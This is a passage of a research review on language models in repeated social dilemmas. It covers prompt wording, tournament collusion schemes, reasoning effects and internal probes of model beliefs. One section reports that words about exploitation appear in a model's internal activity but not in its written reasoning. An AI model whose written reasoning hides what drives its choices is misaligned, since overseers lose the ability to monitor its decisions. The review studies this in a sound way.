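GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its moves with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 points, so chance can't explain it. Several of the smaller differences could easily be chance, including Gemini's 9.0 and 13.8 points, especially since each is the largest of several comparisons.

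One description of the game used moral language, calling the options "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and another stressed risk. The moral version generally increased cooperation. GPT-5.2 already cooperated almost all the time with the paragraph persona used in these tests, so moral language could raise its rate only slightly. Moral language might have a larger effect on a model that starts out defecting.

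The prompt's format often has a larger effect when a model plays against its own copy. For GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed cooperation by 27 points on average against the four programs and by 75 points against its own copy. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, but about 9 points smaller for DeepSeek.

Suppose a change of format lowers a Grim player's chance of opening with cooperation from 100% to 70%. Against a program that always cooperates, its cooperation rate also falls to 70%. Against a copy of itself given the same format, both players open with cooperation in only 49% of matches, and every other match ends in mutual defection. The cooperation rate over ten rounds is then about 51%.

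Ye and colleagues conclude that a claim of stable cooperation in this game is "implementation-sensitive". That is fair, but every version of the persona included an instruction to maximize payoff. The results therefore show how unevenly models act on that aim, and reveal little about what they would do if the prompt gave them no aim.

### Stories, numbers and languages

The story told around a game can also change the result. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares two descriptions of the same payoffs, one as a business matter and the other as sharing between friends. Across three models and four games, the friendly version raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. This figure is based on rates reconstructed from earlier publications, with a cautious downward adjustment, not on new observations of the models.

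*GT-HarmBench* (2026) covers more models and moves in the other direction, from realistic stories toward bare numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken (a related game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players), 14 models chose the action that maximized the players' combined payoff 10.6 percentage points less often when the stories included explicit payoffs. Given 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs, the vast majority of models defected. Models may treat a prompt without a story as a game theory exercise, so it may be less neutral than it looks to a researcher.

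Multiplying every payoff by the same number can change how much a model cooperates, even though the incentives stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports that cooperation by five commercial models changed substantially across ten payoff scales, often in opposite directions. The effect also depended on whether the prompt was in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic.

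*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found no such effect from multiplying all payoffs by 3 or by 10. Its models also saw a score for how similar the opponent was, which may have given them a more useful basis for their decisions. Increasing only the benefit of cooperation to the other player, which does change the game, led several models to cooperate with less similar opponents, but GPT's choices stayed the same.

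### Personas with a life story

A persona can also describe a character without stating an aim. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 such personas for *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, including a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit and a teacher who keeps her word. Four small models with downloadable weights played each persona at two levels of randomness, making 160 matches of 15 rounds each. The opponent was GPT-4.1 mini, which had no instructions about how to play. The players talked in Portuguese before each choice, and the payoffs were Axelrod's.

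Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most, while self-interested and analytical ones exploited their opponent more often. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 cooperated almost uniformly, even though a quarter of the personas were self-interested. The two Gemma models varied much more. A selfish biography evidently affects some models less than a direct order to exploit affected the five models in Pal and colleagues' study.

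The comparison is loose because the models, the language and the conversation all differed. Each combination of persona, model and randomness setting had only one match, and the analytical group had only two personas. Ministral often announced its decision during the conversation, which gave GPT-4.1 mini an unusual reason to trust it.

### Prompts that supply a strategy

Some prompts also suggest how to play. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) mainly studied whether models cooperate more after exchanging a one-word message or after practicing on simpler games. Its prompt for the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma told the model to maximize its total score, to think about "potential strategies like Tit-for-Tat, Always Cooperate, Always Defect", and to "consider reciprocity" in its reasoning. The four-player version said that building trust and reputation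 was "crucial for sustained cooperation".

If the prompt hints at reciprocating and the model plays Tit for Tat, we can't tell whether it would have reciprocated without the hint. This doesn't harm a study that compares training methods, since every group receives the same prompt, but it would be a serious flaw in a study that used the same matches to measure how reciprocal a model is.

Another part of the study shows that such advice can strongly influence play. Groups of four models practiced on short games in which defection pays, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote lessons from the results. The groups then played ten rounds of a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and can pay to punish each other. Players with the lessons in their prompts earned 153.6 tokens on average. Players with the same practice earned 251.1 when Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with bland advice such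 as "Consider your options carefully".

Groups given the lessons ended up worse off than if they had done nothing, since players who neither contributed nor punished would have earned 200 tokens each. Pessimism carried over from the earlier games appeared in 62% of the reasoning samples from players with the lessons, compared with fewer than 5% from players with the bland advice.

### No disposition, or obedience to an aim?

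One interpretation of these results is that the models have no fixed cooperative disposition. A disposition, as defined here, must be stable across wordings, but a single sentence took Claude Sonnet 4 from cooperating in every opening move to cooperating in none. Bullet points changed GPT-5.2's behavior nearly as much. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* draws a similar conclusion and warns against treating measures of cooperation as fixed traits of a model.

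Another interpretation is that the models were following instructions. A kind person can bluff ruthlessly at poker, and a model that defects when told to exploit its opponent may likewise be adopting the aim of the task. All of Pal and colleagues' runs included a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the rest of the text, that read "Follow specified goals". On this view, the added sentences measure obedience, while the plain prompt reveals the models' default, which would be to open with cooperation, continue while the other player does, and defect after being exploited. Most of the models followed this pattern in most of the experiments with neutral wording.

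Instruction-following explains the effects of the added sentences well, since competitive sentences generally led to defection and friendly ones to cooperation. It doesn't explain why the persona's format affected play, because the paragraph, list and table all stated the same aim, and a model that was only following instructions should have played the same way with each. It also doesn't explain why two models stopped retaliating when they were told not to exploit.

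A model's default behavior is hard to define because researchers have to choose which prompt counts as neutral. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always opened with cooperation when told the game had "several rounds" and always defected when told it had a single round. A sensible player can treat the two situations differently, so the change is no sign of instability, but it limits what the default could be. The three models cooperated by default when the other player could respond later, as a purely selfish player might, but not in the single-round game, where cooperating was certain to lower their own score.

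### A test that would separate the two

Neither study alone can show how much the wording matters. Pal and colleagues varied the aim, while Ye and colleagues kept the aim fixed and varied the format, and the two studies tested different models. A better test would vary both with the same models. Researchers would write several versions of each aim, and several prompts with no aim, changing the format, story, labels and order of the options. They would leave out any standing instruction to follow goals, and would include single-round games and known last rounds, where cooperating lowers a player's score.

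If the models have a default way of playing and follow an aim when the prompt gives one, they should play similarly across prompts that give no aim, and across different wordings of the same aim. Their play should change greatly only when the aim changes. If the models have no stable disposition, their play should vary about as much across prompts that give no aim as across prompts that give different aims. A model could also have a stable default that is selfish, and it would then defect whenever cooperating lowered its own payoff, however the researchers worded the situation.

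The test would take 2,500 queries per model: five conditions (four aims and no aim), ten wordings of each, and ten trials of each wording in each of the five situations that define a memory-one rule. Testing five models would take 12,500 queries, less than a third of the roughly 40,000 that Pal and colleagues used, so a study of that size would have plenty left for the single-round games and last rounds. At settings that make a model's replies nearly identical, repeating a wording adds little, so researchers would learn more by using any remaining queries on new wordings.

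## How does the choice of entries shape the result?

People choose which strategies enter a tournament. Entrants to Axelrod's second tournament had read his analysis of the first, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with its winner, Tit for Tat. Entrants who may submit several programs can also design some of them to help a favorite of their own.

### The 2004 anniversary contest

Researchers recreated Axelrod's tournaments in 2004 and 2005, adding a version with noise and inviting entrants to submit more than one player. The most successful entrants in 2004 came from the University of Southampton. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) report entering four teams of 28 players, or 112 in all. Their rivals Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, put the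 whole field at 223 players, so just over half came from Southampton.

Each Southampton player opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. When an ordinary member recognized its team's leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member none. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and defected against everyone else. The winning leader played Tit for Tat against outsiders.

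If noise flips one move in ten, two players will both complete a three-move password correctly only 53% of the time. The team therefore used error-correcting codes, which engineers developed for unreliable communication channels. In 2004 it used a seven-move password that still worked after one flipped move, which raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72%. The next year it used a 15-move password that tolerated three flipped moves, which raised the chance to 89%.

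The leader won with 13% more points than the best player from outside the team. Lewis (2004), in *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, quotes a team member as saying, "Our solution beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy." But against outsiders the leader was playing Tit for Tat, after its password and two cooperative moves. Rogers and colleagues' own experiments show where the extra points came from. They added teams of different sizes to a field of 18 common strategies, with 10% noise:

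| Team players added | Leader's points per round | Plain Tit for Tat's points per round | Round robins won by the team | Contests with selection won by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2.34 | 2.21 | 48% | 61% |
| **3** | 2.43 | 2.17 | 86% | 77% |
| **4** | 2.50 | 2.13 | 92% | 88% |
| **5** | 2.57 | 2.10 | 96% | 94% |

Selection is not a good remedy in the noisy game. It should remove members that sacrifice themselves, but the ordinary members also score well, because they keep cooperating with each other while accidental defections trap most other players in retaliation.

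An ordinary member's cooperation rate is as uninformative as the leader's rank. A member cooperates only with teammates, so its rate roughly equals its team's share of the field. For a team of 28 in a field of 223, that would be about 13%, and doubling the team would nearly double the rate.

Slany and Kienreich had tried the same thing on a larger scale. They submitted more than 10,000 copies of a helper program, of which the organizers accepted one. In a 200-round match, each helper would give its leader 1,000 points and every outsider about 200. A hundred more helpers would have raised the score of their best team leader in the noise-free league from 96,291 to 196,291, and that of Southampton's winner only from 117,057 to 137,057. Slany and Kienreich also entered helpers under an invented person's name, apparently without the organizers noticing. The organizers limited each institution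 to 20 players in 2005, but other entrants had already copied the idea, and a team leader from Slany and Kienreich won the noise-free league.

### Choices made before the first match

Researchers choose which model represents each company in a language-model tournament, and that choice can affect the result even though in most tournaments nobody is trying to bias it. In their revised study of large groups, Willis and colleagues took all three models from their makers' smaller, cheaper ranges and set them to low reasoning effort to save money. Zúñiga Bolívar mixed sizes, and treated GPT-5.4 Mini as the successor to the full-size GPT-4o. Size can greatly affect how often a model cooperates. In Affonso's games, the full-size GPT-4.1 cooperated more than three times as often as the Nano version.

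Zúñiga Bolívar's significance tests compare four models in pairs by how often the aggressive attitude took over, with the plain prompt, equal starting shares and no noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed significantly from each of the other three models, including Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no other pair differed significantly. If Flash had been Google's only entry, the study would have found no significant difference between companies on this test, whereas with only Pro, Google would have differed significantly from both of the other companies.

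The choice of which attitudes to request also affects the result. The population has equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players, but neutral strategies behave almost exactly like cooperative ones, so two thirds of the players are peaceful. With the GPT-4o payoffs in the earlier table, a cooperative player in this population of 12 leads an aggressive one by 0.39 points a round. If the researchers had started with six cooperative players, six aggressive ones and no neutral ones, the lead would have been 0.25.

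Willis and colleagues used four words for each of the two attitudes in their group games, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for one and "selfish" and "opportunistic" for the other. This makes the results less likely to depend on a single word. The strategies for each word resembled those for the other three in its set, except for "collective" in the common resource game.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with code that fails. Zúñiga Bolívar replaced strategies that failed to run, until each attitude had 25 working ones. If complicated strategies fail more often, this biases the library toward simple ones. Willis and colleagues kept the original description and had the model write new code for it, so a bug did not eliminate the strategy. They did not correct code that ran but carried out the strategy wrongly, because they wanted to observe what the model produces. Programming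 mistakes therefore count as part of a model's behavior, as they did for the people whose programs did not work as intended in the LessWrong contests.

Programming skill also affects the comparison when each model codes its own strategies. Willis and colleagues argue that having the model commit to a description before coding reduces this problem, but a model that programs poorly can still implement a good description badly. Using a single translator to turn every model's descriptions into code, as in Zúñiga Bolívar's second study, makes the comparison fairer, but the results then depend on how that translator interprets vague phrases. To separate the effect of the description from the effect of the coding, researchers would need to have several models code the same descriptions.

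### Five hundred runs of one library

Zúñiga Bolívar ran the selection process 500 times for each combination of model, prompt and starting population. If an attitude takes over with probability *p*, the standard error of its observed rate over *n* runs is:

*√(p × (1 − p) / n)*

For 500 runs, the standard error of the takeover rate is at most 2.2 percentage points. This covers only the variation between runs, such as which strategies the players drew and which players spread. All 500 runs draw on the same library of 75 strategies, so the standard error leaves out the variation between libraries. The same model with the same prompt could have written 75 other strategies, with a different takeover rate.

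Suppose that a model, when asked for an aggressive strategy, writes a fairly mild one 20% of the time and "always defect" the rest of the time. A library of 25 such strategies will contain five mild ones on average, with a standard deviation of two. Suppose also that the aggressive attitude takes over in 4% of runs if none of its strategies are mild, and that each mild one adds 2 percentage points. The average over all possible libraries is then 14%, but a library with three mild strategies gives 10% and one with seven gives 18%. A researcher who happens to get seven will report about 18%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, and miss the model's true average by more than two standard errors.

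The full uncertainty has two parts:

*variance of the estimate = (variance between libraries / number of libraries) + (variance between runs / total number of runs)*

In the example, one library and 500 runs give a standard error of 4.3 points. Ten times as many runs with that library would reduce it only to 4.0, but splitting the original 500 runs evenly across ten libraries would reduce it to 2.0.

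The example's numbers are invented, but the first version of Zúñiga Bolívar's study contains a real case. Its two incomplete Gemini 3.1 Pro libraries held 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. After Zúñiga Bolívar completed the 7-strategy library, its most frequent winner in equal, noise-free populations changed from the neutral attitude to the cooperative one. The standard error formula doesn't include library size, so it gives the same precision for 7 strategies as for 75.

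Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that the conclusions hold only for the libraries in the study, but the significance tests treat each run as separate evidence about the model. On that basis, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro (14%) and GPT-5.4 Mini (2%) is about seven standard errors. The gap would be less than three standard errors if Gemini's libraries varied as much as those in the example and GPT's hardly varied at all.

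Researchers could get a first estimate of this variation from the existing strategies by drawing 25 at random from each attitude's 25, allowing repeats, running selection on the resulting library, and repeating this several hundred times. This method can't include strategies that the model might have written but didn't. A better test is to have the model write at least ten new libraries, code each one from scratch, and compare models by the spread of results across their libraries. Generating that many strategies is manageable, since Willis and colleagues collected 512 for each attitude, enough to fill 20 sets of 25.

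### The Concordia contest

When people design the agents, their skill and aims also affect the result. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* attracted 197 participants in 2024, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The agents acted through ordinary language in five kinds of situation, including haggling over fruit, deciding whether to join a strike, and a reality show with rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One language-model component narrated the events and another scored the outcomes.

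Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. The contestants wrote only the code around it, which determined what information an agent stored, what prompts it sent the model, and how it used the output. Most studies in this field instead vary the model and keep the agent design fixed.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe how the organizers tested the agents on 14 scenarios that contestants had not seen, with unfamiliar partners. In some scenarios most of the players were copies of the contestant's agent, and in others it was in the minority. The five best agents and a baseline called the rational agent then played one another. The table gives their ranks by Elo, the rating system used in chess:

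| Agent | Designer's description, in brief | Rank on unseen scenarios | Rank in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Megamind** | Picks the "expert" personality best suited to counter its opponents | 1 | 6 |
| **Fluffyagent** | Builds a model of the situation and the others, then consults a "trusted advisor" prompt | 2 | 2 |
| **Super agent** | Considers the others' states of mind and avoids risk | 3 | 4 |
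| **Cgcal** | Looks for common ground while keeping its own expected profit in mind | 4 | 1 |
| **Loss aversion agent** | Picks the action with the smallest expected loss | 5 | 3 |
| **Rational agent** | Baseline | 16 | 5 |

Megamind ranked first on unseen scenarios but came last in the final, which Cgcal won after ranking fourth. The first ranking had been very close, and Megamind's 24-point Elo lead over Cgcal corresponds to winning about 53% of pairings. Smith and colleagues also recalculated that ranking with four other methods, which put Cgcal anywhere from second to 13th. Two of them would have kept Cgcal out of the final. The order in the final was more stable. Every method put the same three agents on top, though three methods ranked Megamind fourth instead of last.

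The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 15 submissions beat the best baseline. Using a statistical model, Smith and colleagues found only five that were clearly better than the rational agent. The average agent's score was 43% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest.

Much of the ranking may reflect how well teams engineered their agents. In a survey answered by 20 teams, those who rated their programming skills higher tended to finish higher (a correlation of −0.81 with rank, where 1 is best). Knowledge of game theory was weakly correlated with finishing lower. During development, teams could submit an agent for scoring once a day, and they adjusted their designs in response to what was winning on the leaderboard. Several teams said their agents did much worse on the unseen scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents to the public ones.

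Some entrants reused Southampton's idea. The agent Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and another, Sherlock, changed its strategy when it found likely colluders. They came 20th and 23rd on the unseen scenarios, so recognition alone gave them no advantage here.

The organizers built most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding chances for mutual gain. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent is skilled at cooperating, but weak evidence that it would cooperate against its own interest, because a designer who cared only about the agent's own score would have wanted the same agent.

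### Ledger

Softmax's *Ledger*, a continuing online tournament, leaves even less room for differences between models, because Claude makes the decisions in all eight seats and an entry consists only of a prompt. Over 14 rounds, each player meets every other player twice, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of trust or a division of money. All moves are public and players can post reviews of their partners, so a player may benefit from cooperating simply because it protects their reputation.

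Softmax scores each player by the median of its 14 payoffs, a rule it chose to counter teams like Southampton's. Fair play earns 6 coins per meeting, and exploitation earns 10 to 12. If an accomplice gives a player 12 coins in each of their two meetings and the player earns 6 in each of the other 12, its mean payoff rises to 6.9 but its median stays at 6.

Players can also have the same median score despite differences in behavior that matter for judging cooperation. A player that exploits its partner in six meetings and plays fairly in eight has a median of 6, as does one that always plays fairly and one whose partners exploit it six times. After 359 rounds, the standings showed seven entries, all rated 1,000, so the ladder had not yet separated the prompts. If it does, the differences will be between people's instructions to Claude.

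### A round robin of more than 100 models

By contrast, the forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes an informal benchmark that admitted almost everything and ran about 10,000 games among more than 100 models. Within a model series, smaller models generally defected more than larger ones. The correlation between defecting and winning was below 0.5, and one model, GLM-4.5, reached the top 15 while mostly cooperating, often by persuading its opponent to settle for a draw.

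With so many models entered, sizes can be compared within many series, so the result doesn't depend on which model a researcher picked to represent a company. Affonso's figures for GPT-4.1 are consistent with that result. But 100 models form 4,950 pairs, so each pair met only about twice, which is too few games to show much about how any particular pair interacts. A model's overall win rate over about 200 games would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, too large to separate neighbors in a ranking of 100.

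The game also differed from a true Prisoner's Dilemma because two players who informed on each other both received the longest sentence. Mutual defection was therefore the worst outcome, as in Chicken, and defecting was no longer always the better choice. A model could win only by informing on an opponent who stayed silent. Since a model that always cooperated could draw but never win, the ranking is a poor guide to how well a player does by cooperating.

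*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled study, found that recent models consistently defected in single-round social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. This is consistent with the round robin's finding about size, because a large model can defect less than smaller models in the same family when the players can talk and still defect in a single round.

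## Do models cooperate from preference, from recall or from failure to calculate?

At least three things could explain why a model cooperates when defecting would earn it more points. The model may value the joint outcome and accept a lower score for it. It may recall and act on what people have written about a famous game, such as accounts of Tit for Tat's success. Or it may fail to work out that defecting would score higher. All three can produce the same move, but only the first would be a cooperative disposition.

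### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can come apart in four situations:

| Situation | The model values the joint outcome | The model recalls the literature | The model fails to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Famous game in disguise** | Cooperates as before | Changes its play if it no longer recognizes the game | Makes at least as many mistakes as before |
| **Unfamiliar game** | Picks the action with the better joint result | Has no rule to follow, or borrows one that doesn't fit | Makes mistakes in both directions, some of which hurt both players |
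| **Last round of known length** | Cooperates with a cooperative partner | Cooperates if it follows Tit for Tat, defects if it follows the textbook proof | Cooperates, but stops once it compares the payoffs |
| **Opponent that cannot retaliate** | Cooperates | Cooperates if it follows Tit for Tat | Cooperates until it notices that defection goes unpunished |

Recall is hard to identify because it can explain both defection and cooperation. Textbooks prove that defection is best in a single round, while accounts of Axelrod's tournaments recommend reciprocity. The last two situations often don't distinguish recall from preference.

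A model may also cooperate because it has correctly calculated that cooperation serves its own score, which is often true in long games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, six of nine models never cooperated with an opponent described as 0% similar and always cooperated with one described as 100% similar. The models' reasoning regularly mentioned their own payoff but rarely the players' combined payoff.

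### Disguised and unfamiliar games

Payne and Alloui-Cros accept that their models knew a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma literature, but argue that the models were still reasoning, because many of the situations were new and the models played in different styles. Neither point rules out recall, since Tit for Tat applies to any history of moves, including a new one, and two models can favor different remembered rules.

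Disguising a game tests recall more directly. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reworded tic-tac-toe and Nim without changing their structure. In one version, a Gemini model recognized tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning texts but still played almost perfectly. When a story replaced the usual description, recognition fell further, but the quality of play fell much less. The model evidently did not need to recognize this very famous game to play it well.

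New labels are not enough to disguise the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) called the players' two options "Project Green" and "Project Blue", but published explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all mention tit for tat.

The same researchers also used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does, so selfish and cooperative players should both cooperate every time. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did so only about 60% of the time, and their explanations often describe trying to match the other player. GPT-4o, for example, wrote that it was safer to defect again after both players had defected. Matching makes sense in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it lowered both players' scores. The three newer models cooperated in every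 round, so they at least responded to the difference in payoffs.

Tewolde and colleagues tested recent models on the less famous traveler's dilemma. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. Naming $4 is never worse than naming $5 and sometimes better. Once both players rule out $5, the same argument favors $3 over $4, and then $2 over $3. The models defected here too. They could evidently find the selfish answer, but the experiment gave them selfish goals, so the result is weak evidence of what they would otherwise prefer.

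### Does reasoning lower cooperation?

If models cooperate because they fail to calculate, they should cooperate less when they reason before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and can keep them or contribute them to a fund, which is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 of them. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly and in about 33 when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer lowered cooperation by 58%.

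Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials of each game. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can give away 100 points, and the partner receives double. In the dictator game, a player simply decides how much of 100 points to give a partner who has none. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it:

| Models | Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Share given in the dictator game |
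|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, o1** | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking** | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, R1** | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking** | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

The largest drops come from pairs of separately trained models, so differences in training may account for part of them. Only the Claude row compares the same model with reasoning off and on, and its cooperation barely fell.

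Giving in the dictator game is hard to explain as a failure to calculate, since keeping 100 points obviously earns more than keeping 50. Yet every model gave away more than a quarter of its points on average. But DeepSeek-V3 gave away half its points in this game and almost never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each point given is worth two to the partner. A model trying to maximize the joint total would do the opposite. Recall could explain this pattern, because a model could have learned that people often split money equally and that textbooks recommend defection. A preference for equal shares could also explain it, since both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma start with 100 points.

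Two details complicate the results. Li and Shirado told models that "future interaction" was uncertain, which gave even a selfish player some reason to cooperate. In one published example, GPT-4o's list of reasoning steps ended with ensuring self-interest, a goal the prompt had not given. Extra reasoning steps may therefore change a model's goal as well as how well it calculates.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions fell over time.

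*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game of 15 rounds. In each round, each of seven copies of a model chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option. Each copy then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's fund, which grew by 60% and was split equally. The prompts did not give the models a goal.

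| Player | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **People, in an earlier experiment** | 18.3 | – |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning effort** | 12.6 | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
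| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models (the last five rows) contributed less than the others. Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort. The evidence for both findings is thin, because o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview had only one run each.

Llama, the most generous model, may have contributed partly by mistake. In one explanation it wrote that a full contribution would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". But in a group of seven, each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor, who therefore loses about 0.77 tokens before any rewards from others. Llama also mentioned that contributing might bring such rewards, which is a sound selfish reason to contribute.

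Newer results don't show that reasoning generally lowers cooperation. In de Melo and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 43% to 57% for the three older models and from 52% to 57% for the three reasoning models. The groups also differ in training and size, and the reasoning models had to explain every move. Affonso tested two models with reasoning switched on and off. Cooperation differed by half a percentage point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by two points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cooperation can also fall sharply without written reasoning. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B answered without reasoning and cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one earlier round, but 25% when it saw 80.

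### People and models under the same rules

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated an experiment that economists had run with students. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10. Some games had a fixed length, and others continued after each round with a stated probability. The table gives cooperation rates:

| Game | People | Six models, average | Claude 3.5 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
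|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One round** | 10% | 16% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| **0% chance of another round** | 9% | 33% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| **Four rounds** | 21% | 24% | 31% | 3% | 2% |
| **75% chance of another round** | 38% | 38% | 99% | 4% | 1% |

The averages in the last two rows look very similar to human averages, but they combine models that nearly always defected with others that cooperated much more often.

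The first two rows describe the same game in different words. People treated the two versions alike, but Claude 3.5 cooperated in 12 of 32 games described as single-round and in all 32 described as having no chance of continuing. Neither a stable preference for the joint outcome nor a correct calculation would produce that difference. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future triggers cooperation even when no further rounds are possible, which would be a kind of recall. The prompts also told each model that it was a university student, so some models may have been predicting how a student would act.

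The near-perfect defection of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 may reflect recall of the textbook answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than any special skill at working out how to beat an opponent. In the same study, people playing Rock-Paper-Scissors outscored a fairly predictable computer opponent by 25 points on average. o1 finished 8 points behind it, and DeepSeek-R1 finished 53 behind.

### A model's beliefs, sentence by sentence

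A model's moves alone can't show when it made each decision or what it believed about its opponent at that point. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tried to observe both. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before each move. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents. The prompt listed up to ten earlier rounds, gave the chance of another round as 70%, and asked what would best serve the model's "long-run interest".

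After every sentence of reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and added two multiple-choice questions, one about which strategy the opponent was using and one about the model's own next move. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. This table compares the probabilities before the first sentence and after the last:

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before and after | Probability of cooperating, before and after |
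|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2%, 88% | 73%, 17% |
| **Always defect** | 91%, 96% | 66%, 6% |
| **Random** | 0%, 26% | 68%, 13% |
| **Tit for Tat** | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

(The fifth opponent was Grim, against which the best move depends on whether the model has already defected.)

Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation whoever it was playing. Its response to the opponent that always cooperates closely fits a failure to calculate. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in the remaining 23. In another, it became convinced about halfway through its reasoning for round 14 that the opponent would always cooperate, and it turned to defection within about five sentences. A model that valued the joint outcome would have had no reason to start defecting, although an instruction to pursue its own interest could override that preference.

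The model's belief about its opponent generally settled before its choice of move. The median point at which the belief stopped changing was 29% of the way through the text against always defect, 40% against always cooperate and 88% against Tit for Tat. The choice of move typically settled at 98%. For all five opponents, changes in belief also predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse.

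Against Tit for Tat, reasoning made the model less cooperative and also worse at serving its own interest. With a 70% chance of another round, always cooperating earns 10 points on average and always defecting about 7.3. After several rounds of mutual defection, the model often mistook Tit for Tat for an opponent that always defects, so "calculated greed" would be a poor name for its behavior. In 95% of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier and then reasoned its way to the wrong answer.

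### What written reasoning can show about a choice

Written reasoning can be part of how a model reaches a choice. In the results above, the model didn't settle on a move until nearly the end of its reasoning, and removing some sentences changed what it predicted in later ones. These results differ from earlier findings that models often settle on an answer early and that the rest of the text has little effect.

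A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it decides. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that estimates which words a model's internal activity is leading towards. In one round, "exploit" appeared in these estimates 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote it. In 74% of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in the estimates but never in the text, so someone who read only the text would have missed a concern that may have affected the decision. The researchers did not alter the internal activity to see whether the model's move changed, so they can't say how much it mattered.

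Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, found that near-identical choices can come from different internal processes. They recorded four models' internal activity in 144 two-player games, which cover every possible ranking of the four outcomes without ties. Two of the models were Qwen2.5 before and after training to follow instructions. Both versions represented which action the payoffs favored and made almost the same choices. But after the researchers controlled for the payoffs, a stronger internal signal went with choosing the action that game theory recommends only in the trained version.

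Failure to calculate also includes cases where a model has an accurate picture of its opponent but doesn't act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) decoded models' internal beliefs about their opponents and used them to calculate the best response. In about 95% of games, that response would have earned more than the model's actual play.

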